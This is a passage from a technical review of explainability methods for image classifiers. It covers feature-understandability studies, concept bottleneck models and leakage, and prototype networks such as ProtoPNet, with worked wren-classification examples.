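The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and reuse for many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of about the same size. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they were least accurate at locating them and agreed least about what those features were. DINOv2's features were also the most stable across training runs, so features that are reproducible can still be hard to understand.

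Colin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to locality. The foundation models' features tend to fire across large areas and mix an object with its surroundings, so viewers have no clear thing to point at. Across the six networks, locality correlated with localisability at 0.91 and with agreement at 0.82. The first figure may be inflated because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality and to score the clicks. The correlation with agreement is more convincing, since agreement depends only on what participants wrote. DINOv3 also fits the explanation, as its training explicitly encourages local features and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2.

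Networks that matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, also had more understandable features. Matching people's judgements of fine visual detail made no clear difference.

The researchers also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, but six networks are too few to support this. With six, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. Several of the correlations with performance were moderately negative, including one of −0.77 between segmentation (outlining objects) and how well descriptions matched the photos, so better networks might well have less understandable features.

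Colin and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the networks were of one size and that the software that scored the descriptions has its own biases. To check their choice of heatmap, they rescored the clicks with a different method. All the scores fell, but ViT-B stayed first. All the features came from each network's last layer and mattered for predicting ImageNet labels, which may favour networks trained on labelled photos. The participants were members of the public, and an ornithologist might recognise a feature that they could not.

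### Tying concepts to regions

Researchers have recently tried to combine the heatmap's "where" with the concept's "what". Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, built a concept layer on top of CLIP. They first smooth CLIP's patch vectors so that patches of the same object have similar values. They then train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, about 12 of them active per patch, on millions of captioned images. Its objective adds up several reconstruction errors:

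L = Σ_j ‖x − x̂(l_j)‖²

where x̂(l_j) is the vector rebuilt from the first l_j features only. The first group, of about 65 features, has to rebuild the vector alone and so tends to learn broad concepts. Later groups fill in detail.

The system makes one concept the parent of another if the first is active on nearly every patch where the second is active, as "turtle" might be for "turtle shell". Counting by photo instead of by patch could have made "field" a parent of "cow" merely because cows stand in fields. To name a concept, software adds the parents' vectors to the concept's own and then searches for the closest word, because a later feature may hold only the detail that its parents lack.

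A linear classifier that used only these concept activations classified 78.9% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 80.2% for the same kind of classifier using CLIP's original features. Participants in an online study rated more than half of the concepts they saw as mostly or completely consistent.

The evidence for the parent-child links is weaker. Wittenmayer and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to judge 1,000 pairs. In 376 of them, the model found both concepts consistent and a clear direction between them. They report that the direction was right for 300 of those 376, or about 80%. A smaller model checked whether each named concept was present in the photo, which tests only the names. Deleting a concept gives better evidence of its effect on the output. In one example, removing "cake" from the activations took the cake out of a computer-generated caption and left the drink.

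idw's press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes a network that recognises a malignant mole, but the published classification tests use everyday objects and scenes. The concept maps also need careful reading, because a patch's vector in a vision transformer may carry information from other parts of the photo.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, start from words instead in *ConEx*. A language model lists attributes of each class, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron, and a segmentation program searches photos of the class for each one. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the photos and covers enough of the object. To compute the concept vector, ConEx averages the feature vectors of 100 segments that show the attribute and subtracts the average for 100 segments that show other attributes.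 Elisha and colleagues say this is less sensitive to outliers than the trained separator in TCAV. Vectors from segments also matched their concepts better than vectors from whole photos did, with an average similarity of 0.68 against 0.59.

To explain one photo, ConEx multiplies a map of where each concept is present by a map of what contributed to the class score, which it gets from layer-wise relevance propagation. It then weights each concept by how much blacking out its region lowers the class probability, as a fraction of the original probability. For example, if hiding the wren's eyebrow lowered the probability from 0.73 to 0.57, the weight would be (0.73 − 0.57) / 0.73 ≈ 0.22. The maps work only for convolutional networks, so for vision transformers ConEx can rank concepts for a class but can't show where they are in a photo.

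ConEx did better than eight heatmap methods on deletion and insertion tests, though often narrowly. It also came first on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove cleanly. In a study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% with ACE.

These results may not carry over to a classifier that relies on the background. Even if the language model listed "reeds" for Marsh Wren, ConEx would probably discard that concept because reeds don't cover the bird. Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that ConEx excludes spurious correlations, but an explanation that left out the reeds would be unfaithful if the classifier used them.

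## Concept bottleneck models

TCAV and sparse autoencoders search for concepts in a network after training, and they may not find the ones a birdwatcher cares about. With a concept bottleneck model, developers choose the concepts first. They train the network to predict those concepts from the photo and then to choose the species from the predicted concepts alone. If x is the photo, the model computes

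c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here g, the concept encoder, is usually a deep network whose last layer has one output per concept, and f, the head, is often a single linear layer. (These are the usual letters for bottleneck models, so g now comes before f.)

Suppose a second invented wren classifier has two concepts in its bottleneck. For the photo among the reeds, it gives "white eyebrow" a value of 0.9 and "striped back" a value of 0.8, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. Its head computes the margin of Marsh Wren over House Wren as

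margin = 2(0.9) + 1(0.8) − 1.6 = 1.0

so the probability of Marsh Wren is again 0.73. The explanation is this line of arithmetic. The eyebrow adds 1.8, the back adds 0.8, and a constant takes away 1.6.

A birdwatcher looks at the photo again and notices that the "eyebrow" is a dry reed stem in front of the bird's head. She sets the eyebrow concept to 0. The margin becomes 0 + 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, the probability of Marsh Wren falls to 0.31, and the label changes to House Wren. An intervention means changing a concept's value by hand and recomputing the prediction.

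### Training and first results

Researchers had built classifiers on human-chosen attributes by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the idea its modern form and compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** Train g to predict the concept labels and, separately, train f to predict the class from the true concept labels.
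- **Sequential:** Train g first, then train f on g's predictions.
- **Joint:** Train both at once by minimising L_class(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_concept(g_j(x), c_j).

The two L terms measure the errors in predicting the class and each concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. If λ is 0, the concept labels have no influence and the result is an ordinary network.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" uses 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. It also uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes.

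| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays. On the birds, it raised error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over 6 with the other two training methods. The last figure in the table comes from linear classifiers, similar to TCAV's, that predicted the concepts from the ordinary network's activations. They made about three times as many mistakes as the bottlenecks.

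Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, probably because its head had learned from true concept values. But in a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

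The bird interventions also helped, but they were easier than real ones. The attribute labels were unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the same labels. For example, if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows got that label. A simulated correction therefore supplied the species' typical attribute, which a person who couldn't identify the bird might not know. The researchers acknowledge that these results are optimistic.

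They also tested reliance on backgrounds by pasting each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffling the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. This protection depends on which species are in the training data. In a classifier trained only on Marsh Wrens and House Wrens, the "eyebrow" value could still partly encode the reeds, as a TCAV vector can.

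### Substitutes for concept labels

A complete set of concept labels for the bird photos has about 1.3 million entries, and most photo collections have no concept labels. Developers have found several substitutes for these labels.

To build a post-hoc bottleneck, developers freeze a trained network, learn the concepts from a separate collection of labelled images, and train a new head that uses only those concepts. For a label-free bottleneck, they use a model such as CLIP to score how well each concept's name matches each training photo, and treat the scores as labels. Some also ask a language model to write the list of concepts.

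All of these can produce an accurate classifier whose concepts don't mean what their names suggest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions in the feature space. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photos, classifiers using real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those using the same number of random directions.

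For example, suppose a photo has the features (2, 1) and the original head computes a margin of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. Someone defines two meaningless "concepts", the sum of the features (3) and their difference (1). A new head can compute 0.375 × 3 + 0.125 × 1 = 1.25 and match the original margin for every photo. Naming the sum "white eyebrow" and the difference "striped back" would not change the margins. With thousands of features, a bottleneck may need far fewer concepts than features to match the original head, because a network's feature vectors tend to vary in relatively few ways.

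To evaluate the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects such as a red striped square, for which the true concepts are known. They gave each bottleneck two heads. One learned from the bottleneck's own concept values, as usual, and the other applied the correct rule for mapping concepts to the 36 classes.

| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy with learned head | Accuracy with correct rule |
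|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head was almost perfectly accurate in every row, so its accuracy could not be used to tell that some of the concepts were wrong. With the detector's labels, the correct rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time.

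The second row shows the risk of learning concepts from other images. Stripes in an abstract pattern and stripes on a small square produce different features, although "striped" is the correct label for both. To check for this problem without concept labels for the new task, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose training a simple classifier to tell the two collections of images apart by their features. The more easily it succeeds, the less likely the concepts are to transfer. In their tests, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors.

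Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out in training, but systematic errors do not. If CLIP labelled a white eyebrow as present whenever it detected reeds, the bottleneck would learn to detect reeds in place of the eyebrow. The researchers measure systematic error by correlating the labelling errors with the network's features. By that measure Grounding DINO was slightly better than CLIP and DINOv3, even though its labels gave by far the worst result with the correct rule, so the correlation is not enough to choose a labeller. Grounding DINO learned from natural photos and often missed concepts in these drawings, so its poor result may not carry over to birds.

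A list written by a language model may also leave out an attribute that matters or include one that the network can't recognise.

A spatially aware version from 2025 also shows where in the photo it found each concept. A network can do this by computing a value for "white eyebrow" at every position on its grid before combining the values into one number. The grid then serves as a heatmap, and a birdwatcher could check whether the "eyebrow" was on the bird's head or in the reeds. This would help because a correct concept value can come from the wrong place. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined heatmaps of concept predictions and found that accurate predictions sometimes relied on features that didn't belong to the concept. The usual cautions about heatmaps still apply.

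### How a concept value carries the label

Leakage is information that a predicted concept value carries beyond what the concept means. It can occur even when every concept prediction is correct.

Suppose a bottleneck has to distinguish Marsh Wrens from Carolina Wrens, which also have a white eyebrow. The correct value of "white eyebrow" is 1 for both, so the concept can't separate them. In joint training, however, the network can learn to output 0.95 for Marsh Wrens and 0.75 for Carolina Wrens. Both values count as "present", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The head then computes the margin of Marsh Wren over Carolina Wren as

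margin = 20 × eyebrow − 17

which gives 2.0 for a Marsh Wren and −2.0 for a Carolina Wren. The classifier gets every bird right, apparently by checking for an eyebrow that both species have. The encoder may really be using the reeds, or the colour of the back, and passing the answer through the decimals of the eyebrow value.

A birdwatcher looking at a Carolina Wren would see a value of 0.75 for the eyebrow and might change it to 1, since the eyebrow is plainly there. The margin would then rise to 3.0 and the label would switch to Marsh Wren, because her correction, though true, would erase the information the head relied on.

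Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures of leakage. Both use entropy, H, which is the amount of uncertainty about a quantity, and mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Concept-task leakage compares what the predicted concept ĉ_i and the true concept c_i reveal about the class y:

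CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

With equal numbers of Marsh Wrens and Carolina Wrens, the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. The true eyebrow label removes none of it and the predicted value removes all of it, so the leakage score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that one predicted concept carries about another:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

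Some overlap is legitimate, because birds with a white eyebrow may be more likely to have a striped back. The second term subtracts this overlap. Interconcept leakage can help a model, since a value for "white eyebrow" that also encodes the back gives the head useful information when the "striped back" prediction is wrong. But someone who corrects the eyebrow value may unintentionally change what the head receives about the back.

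Accuracy does not reveal either kind. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint bottlenecks on artificial images of three-dimensional shapes, one with a λ of 0.1 and one with 0.01. Both had perfect accuracy on concepts and classes. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared each model with a head trained on the true concepts. The model with a λ of 0.1 matched that head, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate.

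Across eight test settings, concept-task leakage correlated with this loss of accuracy, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. Interconcept leakage generally correlated less strongly. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. That measure also gave fairly high scores to hard bottlenecks, which can't leak because they round each concept to 0 or 1 and train the head separately on true labels.

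The researchers also found more leakage when the encoder passed on raw concept scores instead of probabilities, since raw scores can hold more extra information. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a task that needed a non-linear one increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 often spoiled the training.

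### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models go further than raw scores and represent each concept by vectors. From each photo, the encoder computes one vector for "eyebrow present", v⁺, another for "eyebrow absent", v⁻, and a probability p that the eyebrow is there. The head receives the mixture

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Developers also apply interventions at random during training so that the head learns to respond to them.

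These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks, even with few concepts. Parisini and colleagues note that removing up to 90% of the concepts from the bird data barely changed accuracy, which suggests that most of the accuracy did not come from the listed concepts. Both vectors are computed from the whole photo, and training requires only that they predict p correctly, so either can contain information about the reeds, the back or the species itself.

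Interventions on these models often succeed despite the leakage, possibly because of another form of leakage. When training includes interventions, the network can learn to put more information about the class into the vector that the correct answer will select. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. A person who correctly reports the eyebrow would then improve the prediction partly by selecting the vector with more information about the species.

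### Whether leakage should go

Researchers disagree about whether to eliminate leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the training objective causes it. Training rewards each inner value for predicting its concept but doesn't discourage it from encoding other information. In the worst case, the value could encode the entire photo and still satisfy the objective.

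Their remedy adds a penalty for any information in the value that the concept label alone could not predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the raw value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It would pull the "white eyebrow" value towards 3 for both Marsh Wrens and Carolina Wrens, removing the difference that revealed the species. The penalty also makes interventions simpler. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite raw value, so Koh and colleagues had to pick a high value from the training data to stand for "present". With the penalty, a person can use 3.

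In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) instead add a version of the concept-task leakage score to the training loss. They work with news articles and the accompanying photos. In their preliminary tests, concepts leaked more when the model detected them poorly, and the two kinds of leakage tended to rise together. They therefore expect reducing one kind to reduce the other.

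*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) presents the opposing case. Espinosa Zarlenga, who was also lead author of the work that introduced concept embedding models, argues that concept lists are almost always incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every attribute that will matter. A model without leakage can use only the listed concepts, so it will be inaccurate and people will not use it. A practical model therefore needs some way to pass on the missing information.

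He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The inner values must retain everything in the photo that helps predict the class and is not covered by the concepts. The information about each concept must also sit in a separate part of its representation, so that an intervention can change the concept without destroying the rest. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = L_class(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

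L_int is the error in the predicted class after someone has set every concept to its true value. A model with a low L_int predicts the class well when all its concepts are corrected, at least on the training data.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photos with only 22 concepts. One model had those 22 values plus 500 unlabelled values that could encode anything. Its species accuracy was 73.3%, against 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the 22 concepts alone. It predicted the concepts about equally well and also responded well to interventions. He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' heads. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as between two training runs of the independent bottleneck (4.5). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

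These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they are less convincing as evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable. The five largest weights can be the same while hundreds of smaller ones add up to a larger effect, and much of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from the unlabelled values, which a birdwatcher who read only the named concepts would miss. Successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because alignment leakage can make them succeed for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the concept.

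Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same short list of concepts explains no more and is less accurate. Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that if the available concepts can't predict the class and no more labels can be obtained, developers should accept that the task is unsuited to a bottleneck. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may encode information about spread in the grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

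The biopsy example seems the stronger argument where someone has to approve each decision. Without leakage, a bottleneck model with an incomplete concept list performs badly, so its developers will notice the gap. Leakage hides the gap by improving the model's accuracy. For sorting holiday photos of birds, that extra accuracy may well be worth more than a complete explanation.

### Robots with known concepts

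Such questions are hard to settle partly because many studies use the bird photos, whose attribute labels are noisy and incomplete. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on bottleneck models since 2020 used these photos. The researchers instead generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, called Glorps and Drents, with a known rule that determines the type from the shape of body parts. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots correctly. The table shows how a standard bottleneck did with different lists of concepts, before and after the researchers corrected every concept they judged uncertain. The last two rows use a label-free bottleneck.

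| Concepts | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

A person and the bottleneck together could beat the ordinary network with the right concepts, but not with the annotator's list, because the training sample included only six of the ten kinds of foot. For robots with one of the other four kinds, every foot concept was false, so a person correcting the concepts could not indicate whether the foot was pointed or flat. Even with all its concepts correct, the bottleneck got only 77% of those robots right, compared with 92% of the others. Concept embedding models and two other designs can pass extra information to the head, but none of them beat the ordinary network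 with this list either.

In the last two rows, correcting the concept values made the model less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's own concept values to 0 or 1. This didn't change whether any concept was marked present or absent, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The head had been relying on the decimals, as in the invented Carolina Wren example. Anyone with a bottleneck model can run this check, because it requires no concept labels.

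The value of corrections also depends on which mistakes the corrector makes. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect ones would have, while the language model's brought only 11%. Most of the language model's errors were about whether the robot had knees, which was also the concept that the bottleneck most often got wrong.

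In a second benchmark, models judge whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column or block contains every digit once. Each model could leave difficult grids to a person but had to be right on 99% of those it decided. The standard bottleneck decided 79.8% of the grids, and the ordinary network 2.6%. When the images were blurrier, the bottleneck's share fell to 58.8%, although its concept predictions were only a few percentage points worse. A grid is valid only if all 27 concepts are true, so small errors accumulate. If each concept prediction were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of grids would have at least one wrong prediction, and at 3%, 56% would. Bird classifiers should be less sensitive to concept errors, because one wrong attribute rarely rules out a species.

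### What a low leakage score can miss

A leakage score near zero doesn't show that a model uses its concepts properly, because the score only compares amounts of information. Suppose the "white eyebrow" value in a classifier for Marsh Wrens and House Wrens tracks the reeds instead of the eyebrow. If every Marsh Wren in the data has a white eyebrow and no House Wren does, the true concept already determines the species. The predicted value can't give more information about the species than that, so its concept-task leakage is zero whatever it responds to.

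The score can also measure the wrong part of the model. In concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage in the probabilities fell as they gave concept labels more weight in training, while information about other concepts built up in the vectors, which the model's head uses.

A model may even bypass its concepts and compute the label directly from the image. Its concept values then need not carry hidden information about the label, so they could score close to zero on a measure of that information while playing no part in the prediction. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an energy-based bottleneck that predicts the label from its encoding of the image until someone intervenes. With concepts labelled by CLIP, it classified 83.8% of the robots correctly before any intervention. After at most one concept per robot was corrected to its true value, it classified 66.2% correctly.

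Two experiments can test more directly what the model uses. Changing the eyebrow value and recomputing the margin shows whether the head uses that value. Painting over the eyebrow in the photo and, separately, replacing the reeds shows whether the value depends on the bird or on its surroundings.

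## Prototype explanations

A prototype explanation shows an example, which someone who doubts a concept's name may prefer. What the example can show depends on how the software selected it.

One kind of prototype is a whole image that is typical of its class. For Marsh Wren, software could average the feature vectors of all the Marsh Wren training photos and pick the photo closest to the average. This is a global explanation, because the photo is the same whichever Marsh Wren the classifier has just labelled. A nearest training example, the training photo most similar to the new one, is specific to the new photo but usually plays no part in the prediction. A learned part prototype is a feature vector for a small piece of an image, such as the stripe above a wren's eye. The network computes its class scores from how closely the new photo matches these vectors.

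### How ProtoPNet scores a photo

The best-known network with part prototypes is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues described in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, rebuilt it on a ResNet-50, where it works like this:

1. Run the photo through the backbone and keep the last grid of features. Two small extra layers shorten the vector at each position to 128 numbers. A 7 × 7 grid gives 49 patch vectors.
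2. Compute the squared distance, d², between every patch vector and every prototype. A prototype is also a list of 128 numbers, and each bird species has ten of its own.
3. Turn each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. For each prototype, keep only the highest similarity over the 49 positions.
5. Multiply these similarities by the weights of a linear layer and add them up to get the class scores.

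The similarity rises steeply as the distance shrinks. If ε is ignored, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Suppose a third invented wren classifier has two prototypes per species, with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for all others. The table describes the prototypes only for convenience, because the network has no names for them.

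| Prototype | Squared distance of best match | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh Wren: pale stripe over the eye | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Marsh Wren: streaked back | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| House Wren: plain face | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| House Wren: barred wing | 1.2 | 0.61 |

Marsh Wren scores 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30 and House Wren scores 0.69 + 0.61 = 1.30, so the margin is again 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. The explanation would show the new bird's eyebrow beside the stored one, with their similarity of 1.61, followed by the next-best match.

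The House Wren prototypes score a combined 1.30 even though the bird is a Marsh Wren. Step 4 always returns a best position, even when nothing in the photo closely resembles the prototype. Viewers therefore need the similarity as well as the pair to judge a match.

### From learned vectors to real patches

Training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides the usual classification error, it minimises a cluster loss and a separation loss, which for one photo are

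L_cluster = min d² over all patches and all prototypes of the correct class

L_separation = −(min d² over all patches and all prototypes of other classes)

For the wren photo, the cluster loss is 0.25 and the separation loss is −1.0. Lowering the cluster loss pulls at least one patch of every Marsh Wren photo towards a Marsh Wren prototype. Lowering the separation loss pushes the closest patch away from the House Wren prototypes.

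At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any image. ProtoPNet therefore replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from the training photos of its class, so the prototype can be displayed as a crop from a training photo. The replacement changes all the similarities a little, so a final round of training adjusts only the linear layer, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero.

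Chen and colleagues started the weights for other classes at −0.5. In the example, this would make every House Wren match count against Marsh Wren and widen the margin to 1.5. Schlinge and colleagues started them at 0 because otherwise too few weights ended up at zero. Even so, on bird photos the trained layer had roughly one negative weight for every four positive ones. A statement like "this looks like that" leaves out this negative evidence.

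### Trees and channels

ProtoTree, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each fork holds one prototype, and the strength of its best match determines which branch the photo takes. In a hypothetical tree, photos that match the pale stripe might go right, towards Marsh Wren and Carolina Wren, while the others might go left, towards House Wren. Because several species can share a fork, a tree for 200 bird species needs only about 200 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000. The explanation is the photo's path through the tree. At some forks, the photo may take a branch because nothing in it matched the prototype, so the viewer has no pair of patches to compare.

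PIP-Net (Nauta et al., 2023) has no stored prototype vectors. It treats every channel of the backbone as a prototype and applies a softmax across the channels at each position, so that each patch belongs mainly to one channel. The network then takes each channel's highest value over all positions and multiplies it by a non-negative weight. To give the channels some meaning, training takes two altered versions of the same patch, with different colours or brightness for example, and rewards the network for assigning both to the same channel. This should favour channels that respond to a stripe over channels that respond to the lighting. PIP-Net also skips the replacement step, so none of its prototypes is a real training patch, and a person has to work out what a channel stands for from the patches that activate it.

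Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on the same bird photos with the same backbone. They also included ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes but keeps the weighted sum.

| Network | Correct species | Prototypes in use | Active in an average photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest in the photo. The figure for ProtoPNet somewhat exaggerates the problem, because only about 0.7% of its final weights were not zero. That is around 14 prototypes per species, so most of the 1,348 have no effect on a given species' score. The researchers did not use the original training settings and expected all three networks to be less accurate than in the original studies.

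### Alike to the network and alike to the eye

"This looks like that" is a claim about appearance, but the network computes closeness in feature space. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2021. They found, as Schlinge and colleagues recount, that ProtoPNet performs badly on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network, and on images with traces left by compression. People barely notice these changes or traces. If most of the Marsh Wren photos in a training set were heavily compressed and few of the House Wren photos were, a patch could match a Marsh Wren prototype because of the compression, while a viewer who saw two birds' heads would assume that the match was based on the heads. Hoffmann and colleagues meant this as a warning, not a rejection of the method.

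Even without such tricks, a single pair of patches is ambiguous. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by showing several patches for each prototype. In their design, ProtoConcepts, each prototype is a ball in feature space with a centre and a radius. All patches inside the ball get the same maximum similarity score, so the explanation can display any training patch found there. Training favours small balls that still contain patches from many photos. Accuracy hardly changed, and on one backbone it was 80.7%, compared with 80.1% for ProtoPNet.

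In one example, a ProtoPNet prototype for the Ruby-throated Hummingbird showed a red throat. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype included both red and grey throats, and seemed to represent the change from a darker head to a white breast. A viewer who saw only one red-throated patch from the ProtoConcepts prototype would have wrongly concluded that it represented a red throat. The two networks learned their prototypes separately, so this doesn't show that the ProtoPNet prototype also ignored the red.

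Ma and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. For each of ten bird photos, participants saw the explanations for the network's two most likely species and chose which one they thought it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Ten photos is a small sample, and even with ProtoConcepts people got over a third of the answers wrong. Participants did not see the class probabilities, and ProtoPNet's pictures alone apparently gave them little idea of which species had the stronger evidence.

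To measure the sensitivity that Hoffmann and colleagues described, Schlinge and colleagues slightly altered the brightness, contrast, colour, noise, compression and sharpness of test photos, all at once, and recorded how far the matches moved and how much the similarities changed. PIP-Net was the most robust, as expected, because its training rewards it for ignoring such changes. The result suggests that training can reduce the sensitivity. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on photos of ten kinds of animal than on bird species or car models. The researchers infer that it relies on simpler features when the classes are easier to tell apart.

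### Whether the box marks what matched

ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matched by enlarging its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photo and drawing a box around the region with the highest values. This assumes that each patch vector describes only the pixels at its own location, which is rarely true deep in a network. The box could enclose the wren's eyebrow even if the similarity came partly from the reeds beside it.

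Sacha and colleagues published a benchmark for this fault, called spatial misalignment, in 2024. It alters the photo outside the box and checks whether the match stays the same. If s and s′ are the similarities before and after the change, and B and B′ are the boxes, two of its measures are

change in similarity = |s − s′| / s

movement of the box = 1 − |B ∩ B′| / |B ∪ B′|

Both should be close to zero if everything that matters is inside the box. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to compare its network with earlier ones. The network leaves a trained backbone unchanged and learns a codebook, a list of vectors each near the centre of a group of similar patch vectors. A softmax then compares each patch with all the vectors in the codebook, and a linear layer with no negative weights adds up the best matches.

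| Network | Change in similarity | Movement of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.8% | 11.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.11% | 0.37% | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| ProtoViT, transformer | 2.9% | 21.7% | 85.4% | 82.8% |
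| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07% | 20.3% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

The fault is serious for ProtoPNet. In the wren example, a change of 23.7% would shift the eyebrow's similarity of 1.61 by about 0.38, more than a third of the margin, even though the eyebrow itself had not been altered.

ProtoQuant's predictions are much more stable, and its accuracy falls by less than two points on either backbone. Some of that may come from stronger backbones, since the starting accuracies differ so much. The box remains a problem, because in the transformer version it moves by about 20% even though the similarities hardly change. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to current methods for drawing boxes being inaccurate. They may be right, but the box is what the user sees. The similarities may also change so little partly because the softmax can hold a clear match near its maximum of 1 whatever happens around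 it.

The InfoDisent row shows why the two measures aren't enough. Its similarities and boxes barely change, but its accuracy falls by over 16 points, so something the measures don't capture must be changing the predictions.

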